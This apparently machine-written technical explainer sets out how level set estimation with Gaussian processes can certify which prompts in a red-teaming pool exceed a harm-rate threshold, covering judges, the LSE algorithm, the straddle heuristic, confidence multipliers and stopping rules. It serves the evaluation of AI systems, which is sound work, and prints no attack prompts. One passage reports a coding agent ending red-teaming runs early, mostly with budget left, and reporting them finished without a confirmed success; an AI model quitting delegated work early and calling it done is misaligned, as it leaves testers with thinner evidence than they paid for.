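# Level set estimation for red teaming: certifying which prompts exceed a harm-rate threshold

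## Red teaming, harm rates and Gaussian processes

Level set estimation sorts a set of inputs into those where an unknown function is above a threshold and those where it is below, using as few measurements as possible. *Active Learning for Level Set Estimation* (Gotovos et al., 2013) gives a typical environmental example, mapping the areas of a lake where chlorophyll from algae exceeds a level chosen by field experts. Each reading uses time and battery power, so the choice of where to measure next matters.

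Testing an AI system can take the same form. The inputs are prompts, the function is how often the system responds harmfully to each one, and every measurement is a call to the model, which costs money and takes time. If the method works here, a tester could identify which prompts on a list make the system misbehave more often than an agreed rate, using far fewer calls than it would take to measure every prompt separately. Whether it works depends mostly on how harm rates vary from one prompt to the next.

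### Prompts, judges and harm rates

Red teaming means testing an AI system with inputs chosen to bring out harmful behaviour. The glossary entry *artificial intelligence red-teaming* from NIST, the US standards agency, describes it as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". A human expert or an attack program sends the system a prompt, and a judge marks the response as harmful or not. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) defines the judge as a function J that takes the response and the prompt and returns 1 or 0. The judge can be a person, a simple rule that looks for certain phrases, or another language model.

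Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so one prompt can draw a refusal on the first try and a harmful answer on the second. Each prompt x therefore has a harm rate, f(x), the probability that the judge marks the system's response to x as harmful. With L(x) standing for the response:

f(x) = P[ J(L(x); x) = 1 ]

Suppose a tester counts a prompt as unsafe if its harm rate is above a threshold, h, of 5%, and a prompt draws a harmful answer in 3 of 100 tries. The prompt could still be unsafe even though its observed rate of 3% is below the threshold. A prompt with a true harm rate of 6% would give three or fewer harmful answers in 100 tries about one time in seven.

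A harm rate also belongs to a particular judge. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, ran eight automated judges over identical outputs. On the same 520 responses from Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, one widely used classifier (HarmBench) marked 1.9% as successful attacks and another (OpenAI Moderation) marked 7.7%, while a human annotator marked 5.0%. HarmBench mostly missed fake news and fake reviews. OpenAI Moderation flagged refusals, largely because they mentioned bombs or weapons. These are averages over many prompts, but the same thing can happen to a single prompt. If the judge catches a share TPR of truly harmful responses and wrongly flags a share FPR of harmless ones, then a prompt with a true rate α will appear to have the rate

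TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α)

which is the formula Chouldechova and colleagues give for attack success rates. A judge that catches 90% of harmful responses and wrongly flags 3% of harmless ones would turn a true 3% into an apparent 5.6%. At low harm rates, false alarms can matter more than misses.

The function f also depends on the system's settings, such as the system prompt and the temperature, which controls how random the output is. So f(x) is well defined only once the tester has fixed the model version, the settings and the judge.

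### Finding, estimating and certifying

People use red-teaming results to support three rather different claims, and level set estimation is aimed at only one of them.

The easiest claim to support is that a harmful response exists. Engineers who test aircraft and self-driving cars call the search for one falsification. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) defines falsification as finding any input that makes the system violate its specification. Much AI red teaming works this way, and according to *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), exercises end as soon as harmful content appears. Stopping there is reasonable if the aim is to find and fix bugs, but a single harmful answer only shows that f(x) is above zero. A prompt with harm rate p produces at least one harmful answer in K independent tries with probability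 1 − (1 − p)^K. For the 3% prompt and 100 tries, this is about 95%, so a persistent tester will very likely "break" a prompt that is under the threshold.

Finding no harmful outputs in red teaming is weak evidence that a model is safe. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that failing to identify risks does not mean the risks are low, because the result depends on who is on the red team, how many rounds they get and what tools the model can use.

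A second kind of claim estimates how often a system fails on a fixed distribution of inputs. In AI work, the usual measure is the attack success rate. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) works out how much a benchmark with no failures can show about a category of harm. Above a certain harm rate, a benchmark of modest size is strong evidence that the category is safe to that level, but below that rate no benchmark of feasible size is enough. This cutoff falls as 1/n, where n is the number of prompts in the benchmark.

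An average harm rate can't identify the prompts responsible. A prompt pool is the finite list of candidates from which the tester picks. If a pool of 1,000 prompts has an average harm rate of 1%, every prompt might be at 1%, in which case none exceeds a 5% threshold, or 20 prompts might fail half the time and the other 980 never. Chouldechova and colleagues saw a milder version of this when they sampled responses to 100 harmful prompts from two Llama 2 chat models under 49 different output settings. The average success rate on a single try stayed at about 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the rates of individual prompts changed: many fell as the temperature rose, while more prompts went from practically zero to slightly above it.

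Certifying a region means making a claim about every prompt in the pool. Gotovos and colleagues set the task up as follows. Given a finite set D of inputs and a threshold h, put each x in D into one of two sets:

H = {x in D : f(x) > h} and L = {x in D : f(x) ≤ h}

For red teaming, D is the prompt pool and H is the unsafe set. (The technical literature calls H the superlevel set or excursion set.)

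In some fields engineers can prove claims of this sort with formal verification, which uses a mathematical description of the system to either find a failure or prove that there is none. But Corso and colleagues note that networks with millions or billions of parameters are generally too large for this method. The alternative is black-box testing, where the tester sees only inputs and outputs, but a complete proof could then take a prohibitive or even infinite number of samples. The realistic goal is a statistical claim about a finite list of prompts, with a stated chance of being wrong.

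The question is which prompts a tester can declare above or below the threshold with a limited number of model calls, and with what assurance. Testing each of 1,000 prompts 100 times takes 100,000 model calls and as many judgements, and 100 tries were not enough to settle the example above. To do better, the tester has to use results from one prompt to learn about others, which requires an assumption about how their harm rates are related. Gotovos and colleagues call the task "a hopeless endeavor" when samples are few and no such assumption is made. The usual way to supply the assumption is a Gaussian process. *ProEval* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), an AI evaluation framework from Google DeepMind, uses one both to estimate average scores and to look for inputs above a failure threshold.

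### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process is a probability model over functions. Rasmussen and Williams (2006), in the *Regression* chapter of their textbook on the subject, define it as a collection of random variables, any finite number of which have a joint normal distribution. For the prompt pool, the model gives the 1,000 unknown harm rates a joint normal distribution with 1,000 means and a 1,000-by-1,000 table of covariances.

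The means come from the prior mean, m(x), which is the tester's best guess for each prompt before any tests. The covariances come from the kernel, k(x, x′), which sets how strongly the values at two inputs are assumed to be correlated. For a single prompt, k(x, x) is the variance of the initial guess. A function can be a kernel only if, for any inputs x₁, …, xₙ and any real numbers c₁, …, cₙ, the sum of all the terms cᵢcⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ) is zero or more (Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues, 2018, *Gaussian Processes and Kernel Methods*). This condition ensures that no weighted sum of harm rates has a negative variance.

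Now the tester measures t prompts and gets the observed rates yₜ. Each observation is the true value plus random noise with variance σ². Conditioning the normal distribution on these results gives a new one, the posterior, with this mean and variance at any prompt x, tested or not:

μₜ(x) = m(x) + kₜ(x)ᵀ (Kₜ + σ²I)⁻¹ (yₜ − mₜ)

σₜ²(x) = k(x, x) − kₜ(x)ᵀ (Kₜ + σ²I)⁻¹ kₜ(x)

Here kₜ(x) is the list of covariances between x and the tested prompts, Kₜ is the table of covariances among the tested prompts, mₜ is the list of their prior means, and I is the identity matrix. The posterior mean is the prior mean at x plus a weighted sum of the differences between the observed values and their prior means, yₜ − mₜ, with more weight on tested prompts that correlate strongly with x. The posterior standard deviation, σₜ(x), starts at its prior value and shrinks with more tests on related prompts.

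Two prompts are enough to see this work. Prompt A is the one that gave 3 harmful answers in 100, and nobody has tested prompt B. Before testing, the tester guesses 4% for both, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, and assumes a correlation of 0.8 between them. In squared percentage points, each prior variance is 9 and the covariance is 0.8 × 9 = 7.2. A rate measured from 100 tries has a standard deviation of about 2 points when the true rate is near 4%, so σ² is 4. Then:

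- For A, the mean is 4 + (9/13)(3 − 4) = 3.3%, and the variance is 9 − 81/13 = 2.8, a standard deviation of 1.7 points.
- For B, the mean is 4 + (7.2/13)(3 − 4) = 3.4%, and the variance is 9 − 51.84/13 = 5.0, a standard deviation of 2.2 points.

The tests on A have cut the uncertainty about B by a quarter without a single call on B. Neither prompt is settled, though. Two standard deviations above the mean is 6.6% for A and 7.9% for B, both over the 5% threshold. (Two standard deviations below the mean is less than zero for both, which no harm rate can be. The normal distribution is only an approximation here.)

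More tests on A would not settle whether B's harm rate is below 5%. Even if the tester knew A's rate exactly, a correlation of 0.8 would leave B's rate with a standard deviation of 1.8 points. The correlation would have to be about 0.95 for tests on A alone to place B below 5% at two standard deviations. The number of tests a Gaussian process saves therefore depends on the pool containing prompts whose harm rates really are strongly correlated.

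The second formula does not contain yₜ. As Rasmussen and Williams point out, the posterior variance depends on which inputs were tested and not on the results. With the kernel and noise held fixed, 30 harmful answers from prompt A would have moved the prediction for B to 18%, but the standard deviation for B would still be 2.2 points. A small standard deviation means that nearby inputs were tested, with nearness measured by the kernel, and is not evidence that the kernel is right.

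### Turning text into points

The example simply assumed the correlation of 0.8. In practice it has to come from the prompts themselves, and most standard kernels work on points in space. One that Rasmussen and Williams use throughout is the squared exponential, which for a distance r between two inputs gives a correlation of

exp(−r² / 2ℓ²)

The length-scale, ℓ, is roughly the distance one must move before the function can change much. The function's values at two inputs have a correlation of 0.8 when the inputs are two-thirds of a length-scale apart, and about 0.01 when they are three length-scales apart.

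The distances can come from an embedding, a list of numbers that a model produces to represent a text, with similar texts placed close together. Each prompt becomes a point, the distance between two points goes into the kernel, and the formulas above apply unchanged. Embeddings are popular because they are ready-made and capture some of a text's meaning, but they aren't strictly necessary, since Kanagawa and colleagues note that kernels can be defined on any nonempty set, including sequences. Prompts with similar meanings can still have different harm rates, because a small change of wording can turn a refusal into a harmful answer.

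The choice of kernel sets how abruptly the harm rate can change between similar prompts. The squared exponential assumes an infinitely smooth function. The Matérn family, a standard choice in spatial statistics, has an extra parameter that allows rougher functions. Its roughest common member gives a correlation of exp(−r/ℓ) at distance r with length-scale ℓ, which is about 0.5 where the squared exponential gives 0.8. The length-scale matters at least as much as the kernel. Rasmussen and Williams generated data with a length-scale of 1 and a noise level of 0.1, then fitted models with the wrong length-scale. At 0.3, the fitted noise dropped almost to zero and the error bars grew rapidly away from the data. At 3, the fitted noise rose to 0.89 because the model treated real variation in the function as noise. For red teaming, I expect too long a length-scale to be the more dangerous mistake,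 because the model would treat an isolated unsafe prompt among harmless neighbours as sampling noise.

### What a certificate has to contain

From here on, a certificate is a statement that named inputs lie above or below the threshold h, with an error probability and stated assumptions. For the pool of 1,000 prompts, a certificate might be that, with probability at least 95%, 40 named prompts have harm rates above 5% and the other 960 do not, to within 1 percentage point. This statement would be conditional on the judge, the model version and settings, and the kernel.

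The list of inputs comes first because the claim covers only those prompts, so a paraphrase that is not in the pool is not covered.

The 1 percentage point is the margin, ε. Some prompts will have harm rates very close to the threshold, and telling 4.99% from 5.01% would take an enormous number of tries. Gotovos and colleagues therefore count a classification as accurate if no input is on the wrong side of h by more than ε. A prompt on the safe list could then have a harm rate of up to 6%, and one on the unsafe list could have a rate as low as 4%. With this margin, a firm 5% ceiling requires setting h at 4%.

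The error probability δ, which is 5% here, applies to the whole list. This is a much stronger guarantee than being 95% sure of each prompt separately, which would allow about 50 mistakes in a pool of 1,000. To achieve this, the method sets confidence bounds around each prediction, using a multiple of the posterior standard deviation, and classifies a prompt once its bounds lie entirely above or below the threshold, allowing for the margin.

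The assumptions are the hardest part of the certificate to check. A tester can record the judge, the model version and the settings exactly, but the kernel is harder to verify. The 95% guarantee holds only if the harm rates behave like a draw from the Gaussian process the tester specified. If the kernel treats two prompts as very similar but their harm rates are very different, the bounds can be narrow and wrong, and the certificate will look as convincing as a sound one.

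## How confidence bounds sort inputs and choose the next test

A tester with a prompt pool and a Gaussian process still needs one rule for when to classify a prompt as safe or unsafe, and another for which prompt to test next. Gotovos and colleagues derive both rules from the same confidence bounds in their LSE algorithm. Researchers still use LSE. *Efficient regime boundary detection in discontinuous simulation models* (2026), for example, describes it as one way to find where a simulator jumps from one kind of behaviour to another.

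### One round of LSE

LSE keeps three lists: H for inputs above the threshold, L for inputs below it, and U for inputs it has not yet classified. Every input starts in U. Each round t has five steps.

1. Compute a confidence interval for every input in U from the results so far:

   Qₜ(x) = [ μₜ₋₁(x) − √βₜ σₜ₋₁(x), μₜ₋₁(x) + √βₜ σₜ₋₁(x) ]

2. Keep only the part of it that lies inside all the earlier intervals for the same input:

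   Cₜ(x) = Cₜ₋₁(x) ∩ Qₜ(x)

3. Move x to H if min Cₜ(x) + ε > h. If not, move x to L if max Cₜ(x) − ε ≤ h. If neither holds, leave x in U.

4. Give every input still in U an ambiguity score:

   aₜ(x) = min{ max Cₜ(x) − h, h − min Cₜ(x) }

5. Measure the input with the highest score and update the Gaussian process.

The algorithm stops when U is empty. Other rules, such as the one in *An (ε,δ)-accurate level set estimation with a stopping criterion* (2025), let a tester stop sooner.

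Because of the second step, an interval can shrink but never grow. If all the intervals for a prompt are valid, its true harm rate lies in every one of them, so it also lies in their overlap, and the algorithm gets a tighter interval without extra tests. If one of them is wrong, the error remains for the rest of the run. The sorting is also permanent, since LSE never moves an input back to U.

The ambiguity score is the distance from the threshold to the nearer end of a prompt's confidence interval. At a threshold of 5%, a prompt with an interval from 4.9% to 12% has a score of only 0.1 percentage points, because it is almost certainly unsafe. A prompt with an interval from 2% to 8% has a score of 3 points even though its interval is narrower, so LSE tests it next.

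### Five prompts and two tests

This example uses a pool of five prompts, a threshold of 5% and a margin of 1 percentage point. A, B and C are wordings of one request, and the tester assumes a correlation of 0.9 between any two of them. D and E are about another topic, with a correlation of 0.5 between them and none with the first three. The prior means come from an older version of the model: 3% for A, 4% for B, 5% for C, 6% for D and 7% for E. Every prior standard deviation is 3 points. Each measurement uses 400 tries, so its standard error is about 1 point when the true rate is near 4%. To keep the arithmetic simple, √β is 2 throughout.

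| Prompt | Interval before testing (%) | Ambiguity | After C gives 3% | After D gives 9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −3 to 9 | 4 | −1.7 to 4.5: safe | |
| B | −2 to 10 | 5 | −0.7 to 5.5: safe | |
| C | −1 to 11 | 6 | 1.3 to 5.1: safe | |
| D | 0 to 12 | 5 | 0 to 12 | 6.8 to 10.6: unsafe |
| E | 1 to 13 | 4 | 1 to 13 | 3.1 to 13: unsettled |

LSE tests C first because its prior mean is at the threshold. Suppose 12 of its 400 tries produce a harmful answer. The mean for C moves to 5 + (9/10)(3 − 5) = 3.2%, and its standard deviation falls to 0.95 points. The means for A and B each drop by (8.1/10) × 2 = 1.6 points, and their standard deviations fall to 1.56. All three upper limits are now below 6%, the threshold plus the margin, so LSE puts all three prompts on the safe list without making any calls on A or B.

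Then the algorithm tests D, which has higher ambiguity than E. If 36 of 400 tries draw a harmful answer, D is clearly unsafe. (The noise at 9% would be about 1.4 points, which this simple model ignores.) E's new interval runs from 3.1% to 13.6%, but the algorithm keeps the old upper limit of 13% because it is lower. E's lower limit plus the margin is 4.1%, still under the threshold, so the algorithm would run a third test on E.

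Two tests classified four prompts. But LSE only tests prompts in U, so it will never test A or B. If the real correlation between A and C were 0.3, the rest of the run would not reveal it. A tester who doubts the kernel would have to set aside some calls for prompts that LSE has already classified as safe.

### The straddle heuristic

The ambiguity score grew out of a rule from cosmology. In 2005 Bryan, Schneider and colleagues, in *Active Learning For Identifying Function Threshold Boundaries*, proposed measuring the input with the highest value of

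straddle(x) = 1.96σ(x) − |μ(x) − h|

They called this the straddle heuristic. The first term favours inputs with a large standard deviation, and the second favours inputs with predicted values near the threshold. To test whether both terms were needed, they counted how many experiments different rules took to learn a known boundary. The target was 99% accuracy for the functions of two inputs and 95% for the function of four.

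| Rule for choosing the next experiment | Smooth, two inputs | With jumps, two inputs | Smooth, four inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 617 | 7,727 | 6,254 |
| Largest standard deviation | 207 | 4,306 | 2,320 |
| Most uncertain classification (entropy) | over 10,000 | over 10,000 | 6,121 |
| Chance of misclassification × standard deviation | 113 | 740 | 1,362 |
| Straddle | 106 | 963 | 1,265 |

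The entropy rule did badly because once it finds a point on the boundary, it keeps picking points beside it and stops exploring. The standard deviation rule explores too widely, covering the whole space, including areas far from the threshold. Any rule that combines the two does much better, and the exact combination matters less. Jumps in the function made every rule slower. The straddle rule needed about nine times as many experiments on the function with jumps as on the smooth one. Harm rates can also jump between prompts, so testing prompts may require many more experiments too.

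Bryan and colleagues also warned that the straddle rule can place too many experiments at the edges of the space, where points have few neighbours and the standard deviation stays high. In a prompt pool, these points would be prompts that resemble no others. Testing them may still be useful for a certificate, since tests on other prompts provide little information about them.

The straddle rule was first used to find every combination of seven cosmological parameters, such as the densities of ordinary and dark matter, that fits satellite measurements of the cosmic microwave background. Each simulated universe took about three minutes to compute, and the rule cut computation by an order of magnitude. In *Mapping the Cosmological Confidence Ball Surface* (2007), Bryan, Schneider and colleagues found two separate regions that fit the data, one matching the standard model of cosmology and one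 with a much higher density of dark matter. A search that climbs to the best fit and looks around it can miss a second region. Likewise, an attack program that looks for the single worst prompt can miss other unsafe ones.

Without the intersection step, LSE's ambiguity score equals √βₜ σₜ₋₁(x) − |μₜ₋₁(x) − h|, which is the straddle score when √βₜ is 1.96. Gotovos and colleagues added the sorting rule, the restriction to unsettled inputs and a proof.

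### What Theorem 1 guarantees

The proof concerns functions drawn from a Gaussian process that the tester has specified correctly, measured with independent, normally distributed noise of variance σ². Write |D| for the number of inputs and log for the natural logarithm. Theorem 1 holds for any threshold h, any error probability δ between 0 and 1 and any margin ε above zero, provided that

βₜ = 2 log( |D| π² t² / (6δ) )

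Under these conditions, LSE stops after at most T rounds, where T is the smallest positive integer for which

T / (β_T γ_T) ≥ C₁ / (4ε²), with C₁ = 8 / log(1 + σ⁻²)

With probability at least 1 − δ, the final lists are ε-accurate, meaning that f(x) ≤ h + ε for every input on the safe list and f(x) ≥ h − ε for every input on the unsafe list.

The information gain, γ_T, is the most information that T measurements can provide about the function. It equals the maximum of ½ log det(I + σ⁻²K) over all choices of T inputs, where K is the covariance matrix of the function's values at those inputs. All quantities in the theorem are scaled so that the prior variance is at most 1.

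The theorem's βₜ is chosen so that the chance of any interval ever being wrong is at most δ. For one prompt in one round, the chance that a normal variable falls more than √βₜ standard deviations from its mean is at most exp(−βₜ/2), which equals 6δ/(|D|π²t²). Summing over all |D| prompts gives a chance of at most 6δ/(π²t²) that any interval is wrong in round t. The series 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … sums to π²/6, so the total over all rounds is at most δ, however long the run lasts. Bogunovic, Scarlett and colleagues (2016), in *Truncated Variance Reduction*, state as a lemma that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the bounds hold for every input in every round.

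The t² term divides the total allowed error probability, δ, among the rounds. With δ at 5%, the first round gets 3.04 percentage points, the second 0.76, the third 0.34 and the hundredth 0.0003. A constant β would allow the same chance of error in every round, and over a long enough run the total would exceed any limit. This matters particularly for LSE because it checks all its bounds after every test and its classifications are permanent, so a bound that fails in one round can leave a prompt on the wrong list for good.

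For a pool of 1,000 prompts with δ = 0.05, the multiplier √β is 4.6 in the first round, 6.3 in round 100 and 7.0 in round 1,000. Increasing the pool to a million prompts would raise the round 100 multiplier only to 7.3. If the tester checked the bounds just once, at a time fixed in advance, the calculation could omit the t² term and the multiplier would be 4.5. The number of tests needed to narrow one prompt's interval grows with the square of the multiplier, so checking after every test roughly doubles that number by round 100.

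### Where the limit on testing comes from

The theorem's limit on T follows from bounding the highest remaining ambiguity. An input's ambiguity is at most half the width of its interval, and so at most √βₜ σₜ₋₁(x). By a standard lemma about Gaussian processes, the variances σ²ₜ₋₁ of the tested inputs, each taken just before its test, add up to at most C₁γ_T/4 over T rounds, so their squared ambiguities add up to at most β_T C₁ γ_T/4. The highest ambiguity never rises, because intervals only shrink and inputs only leave U. The last squared ambiguity is therefore no larger than the average, which is at most β_T C₁ γ_T/(4T). Once this bound falls to ε², every remaining input satisfies one of the two sorting rules.

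Halving the margin therefore raises the limit slightly more than fourfold, because β and γ also grow. How fast γ grows depends on the kernel. For a squared exponential kernel in d dimensions, γ_T grows no faster than (log T)^(d+1), and the condition becomes T/(log T)^(d+2) ≥ C/ε² for some constant C. A cross-section of a lake has two dimensions, while text embeddings usually have hundreds. γ grows fastest when testing one input gives little information about the others.

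The limit is very loose even in the easiest case. Suppose all 1,000 prompts have the same harm rate and the tester knows this, so only one number is unknown. The prior standard deviation is 3 points, each measurement of 100 tries has noise of 2 points, and the margin is 1 point. Then γ_T = ½ log(1 + 2.25T), and the theorem's limit is about 3,700 measurements, or 370,000 model calls. Calculating the posterior variance directly shows that LSE would finish after at most about 165 measurements with the same βₜ.

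Part of the gap arises because the proof replaces the ambiguity of the last test with the average over the whole run, and the early tests are far more ambiguous than the late ones. The run's 165 measurements are also too many, because the formula for β adds up 1,000 chances of error as if they were separate, ignoring the correlations between prompts, when there is only one unknown. With a constant multiplier of 3, the run would take 36 measurements. The theorem shows that LSE always finishes and that its lists can be trusted under the stated assumptions, but it is close to useless for budgeting a red-teaming exercise.

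A more serious limitation is that the function itself is random in Theorem 1, so "with probability at least 1 − δ" describes an average over all the functions the Gaussian process might have produced. A tester has one AI system with one fixed set of harm rates. *Dose-finding design based on level set estimation* (Seno, Matsui and colleagues, 2025) proves a version for a fixed function, in a setting where each measurement is a single yes-or-no outcome. (Its limit on the number of measurements has C₁/ε² on the right-hand side, without the 4.) In this version, β depends on B, an upper limit on the function's norm under the kernel, which measures how large and how rough the function is. If the harm rates are rougher than B allows, the guarantee fails. The fixed-function version is easier to interpret, but the tester still has to know something about the harm rates before testing them.

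### The multiplier in practice

Gotovos and colleagues called the theorem's bound "fairly conservative" and set √β to 3 in their own experiments instead of using the theorem's value. The straddle rule uses an even lower value, 1.96. If the tester measures a prompt on its own, raising the multiplier from 1.96 to 6.3 requires about ten times as many tests to get an interval of the same width.

The theorem's guarantee does not hold with the smaller multipliers. With √β at 3 and a correct model, each interval has a 0.27% chance of missing the true value, so in a pool of 1,000 prompts, about 2.7 would lie outside their intervals in any one round. Many of those would still end up on the right list because their rates are far from the threshold, but the tester could not claim 95% confidence in the whole list. In the five-prompt example, the theorem's multipliers would have been 3.6 after the first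 test and 3.8 after the second, and the same two tests would have classified only D. Even C, which the tester measured directly, would have remained unclassified, with an upper limit of 6.6%.

The experiments show that the rule for choosing tests works well. In the lake example, a robotic boat took 2,024 chlorophyll readings in a vertical section of Lake Zurich. Gotovos and colleagues fitted a Gaussian process to the readings, generated values from it at 10,000 grid points, and tested how few of those points an algorithm needed to sample to find the areas above a set concentration. LSE and straddle did about equally well, and both clearly beat a rule that always samples where the standard deviation is largest. *Look-Ahead Acquisition Functions for Bernoulli Level Set Estimation* (2022) explains that rules for reducing uncertainty everywhere waste samples on regions far from the threshold.

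This test favored the methods, though, because the "true" concentrations came from a Gaussian process, so the central assumption held by construction. A second experiment in the same paper is closer to red teaming because it used real values for a finite list of separate items. The values were measurements of how long 1,768 internet servers around the world took to answer a signal, and the task was to use latitude and longitude to find the servers slower than 200 milliseconds. The experiment used 200 servers to choose the kernel's settings and the other 1,568 for the test. LSE and straddle again performed about equally well. However, physical distance has an obvious connection to delay, and it is much less clear that distance in an embedding has the same connection to harm.

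Both experiments used the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged items that are above the threshold with the share of items above the threshold that get flagged. F1 measures how good the lists are on average. Neither experiment measured how often a complete list had no error larger than ε, which is what a certificate guarantees.

Red teamers would probably want to run many prompts at once. The batch version of LSE picks inputs one at a time and updates the posterior variances after each pick, which it can do before any results arrive because the variances don't depend on them. This helps avoid near-duplicates, which tend to fill a batch made up of the 30 most ambiguous inputs. Because the posterior means are out of date until the results arrive, the algorithm has to use wider confidence intervals, and the experiments used a multiplier of 4. Testing in batches of 30 took only slightly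 more measurements than testing one input at a time with the straddle rule.

### Errors on the safe list

LSE uses the same margin for both lists, so it treats wrongly flagging a prompt and wrongly clearing one alike. Its only asymmetry is that it checks the rule for H first, so a prompt that meets both conditions goes on the unsafe list. Equal treatment is reasonable for mapping algae, but in red teaming a wrongly flagged prompt usually leads to some extra review, while a wrongly cleared one may lead a developer to release a system that fails more often than the agreed rate.

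For example, B went on the safe list in the five-prompt run with an upper limit of 5.5%, which is too high to certify that its harm rate is at most 5%.

The tester can fix this by running the algorithm at h − ε, here 4%. A prompt then goes on the safe list only if its upper limit is at most 5%. The tolerance then applies only to the unsafe list, where a prompt may have a rate as low as h − 2ε, or 3%. If the tester applied this rule to the intervals after the test on C, A would still be safe, but B and C would be unsettled again.

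The repair requires more tests when most of the pool is fairly safe, because the cut-off is now closer to the typical prompt. If a prompt's true rate is 3% and its predicted rate is correct, its interval must extend less than 3 points above the mean at the original setting, but less than 2 at the shifted one. Meeting the stricter limit takes about 2.25 times as many measurements if the tester relies on that prompt alone. A smaller margin would reduce false alarms. With ε at 0.25 points and the threshold at 4.75%, no prompt with a rate under 4.5% could be listed as unsafe, but the theorem's limit on the number of tests would rise at least sixteenfold.

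Medical researchers have dealt with unequal errors in another way. They run early cancer trials to find the highest dose whose risk of serious side effects stays below a target such as 30%. Seno and colleagues treat this as level set estimation and choose the next dose by the chance of misclassifying it, min(p, 1 − p), where p is the probability that the dose's risk is below the target. Two doses with p = 0.6 and p = 0.4 have the same score. To favour the safer one, the researchers multiply the score by p^r, which for r = 1 gives 0.24 for the first dose and 0.16 for the second.

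That adjustment changes which doses the trial tests, and it makes sense because testing a toxic dose hurts a patient. Sending an unsafe prompt to a model in a closed test usually hurts nobody, so a red team has little reason to avoid the worst prompts and needs the protection in the sorting rule rather than in the choice of tests.

### Other ways to choose tests and draw the lists

Truncated variance reduction, the method of Bogunovic and colleagues, instead calls an input unsafe only if its whole confidence interval is above h, and safe only if the whole interval is below h. Inputs very close to the threshold stay unsettled, and the method guarantees that each of them is within ε/2 of h. This may suit red teaming better, since a developer can treat the unsettled prompts as unsafe and still have h as a firm upper bound on the harm rate of every prompt classified as safe.

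LSE chooses tests by how ambiguous each prompt is, without accounting for how much a test would reveal about other prompts. Truncated variance reduction adds up the variances of all the unsettled inputs and picks the test that reduces this total most per unit of cost. It is called "truncated" because reducing an input's variance below a target doesn't count. Once the variances of all the unsettled inputs are close enough to the target, the algorithm lowers the target and starts again.

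When every test costs the same, this extra work helps little. On the Lake Zurich data, truncated variance reduction performed about as well as LSE and straddle. The method has an advantage when costs or noise levels differ, as they do in red teaming, where a long conversation costs more than a one-line prompt and a tester can choose between 20 tries and 400. In an experiment with three noise levels at different costs, the algorithm first explored with cheap, noisy measurements and gradually moved to expensive, precise ones. Bogunovic and colleagues found that this mixture could beat the best single noise level. They too considered their theoretical β overly conservative and replaced it with log(|D|t²) for level set estimation, which would give a multiplier of 4.0 for 1,000 prompts in round 100.

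*Active Learning for Level Set Estimation Using Randomized Straddle Algorithms* (2024) replaces β with a new random number each round, drawn from a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom. The multiplier √β then averages about 1.25 and does not grow with the pool or with time. The randomized straddle lists each input as above or below the threshold based only on its posterior mean, and its proof bounds the expected loss. That loss can be small even if the lists are occasionally bad, so this guarantee can't replace the 1 − δ in a certificate.

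A tester can combine the two approaches, however, because the lemma behind the theorem's β does not assume the ambiguity rule. The intervals remain valid whether LSE, the randomized straddle or a human red teamer picks the next prompt, as long as each choice depends only on earlier results. Only the limit on the number of rounds depends on how the tester chooses. A red team could therefore choose prompts by hunch and use the theorem's intervals to decide which ones to certify, as long as every prompt was in the pool from the start.

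The pool must be fixed because the formula for β includes |D|, which would make the intervals infinitely wide if the inputs formed a continuous space. Some methods avoid this requirement. *Multiscale Gaussian Process Level Set Estimation* (2019) divides the space into finer and finer cells and relies on the same fact that the highest ambiguity never rises. *Active Level Set Estimation for Continuous Search Space with Theoretical Guarantee* (2024) sorts the space after a fixed number of measurements and proves that any points left unsettled have values near the threshold. These methods suit inputs such as a dose or a position in a lake, where every point can be measured. Most points in an embedding space don't correspond to any prompt, so a finite pool is the more natural choice for red teaming.

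## When to stop sampling

A tester who stops too early may leave unsafe prompts on the safe list, but continuing too long wastes money on unnecessary calls. LSE runs until it has classified every prompt. Other methods stop when they have spent a fixed budget, when the lists are probably accurate enough overall, or when the total chance of a mistake anywhere in the pool is small. The choice of rule affects both what the tester can certify and how much the testing costs.

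### Fixed budgets

Most red teaming sets a limit on attempts in advance. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026), a study of how far AI agents assist with illicit requests, limits the number of strategies an attacker can try and the number of turns for each, and analyses how soon the first success comes.

A fixed budget suits a search for failures, but it works poorly for classifying a pool of prompts by whether they exceed the threshold. Qing, Knudde and colleagues (2022) point out in *Adaptive sampling with automatic stopping for feasible region identification in engineering design* that nobody can tell in advance how many measurements an accurate answer will need, so a preset number can leave the region badly mapped or waste expensive measurements.

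Letting the tester decide when to stop can be worse. *AgentXploit* (2026) examined 216 red-teaming runs by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In 42.6% of them, the agent reported finishing without a confirmed success, mostly with budget left, and only 13.4% used up the budget.

A spending limit is still useful alongside another stopping rule. With the theorem's β, LSE's confidence bounds hold in every round, so a tester who reaches the limit can certify the prompts already classified and report the rest as unclassified.

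### Classifying every prompt

LSE's own stopping rule ends sampling once every prompt is classified as above or below the threshold, to within the margin. Gotovos and colleagues used margins from 2% to 20% of the largest value in each dataset. If the worst prompt in a pool had a harm rate of 50%, those margins would be 1 to 10 percentage points. A margin much above 1 point makes little sense with a 5% threshold.

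Without a margin, the rule may never stop. If a prompt's true harm rate is 5.1%, it takes about 190,000 tries to place it above 5% at two standard deviations using only its own results. If the true rate is 5.01%, it takes 19 million. A large pool will probably contain a few prompts this close to the threshold.

Engineers who estimate how often a structure fails use a similar rule. They simulate many conditions, such as loads and material strengths, and use a Gaussian process to predict which ones cause a failure. One popular method stops when every prediction is more than two standard deviations from the failure threshold, so each condition has at most a 2.28% chance of being misclassified. *Active learning for structural reliability* (2021), a survey of these methods, calls this rule extremely conservative. It describes looser versions that use the average chance of error or let a small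 share of conditions miss the two-standard-deviation target.

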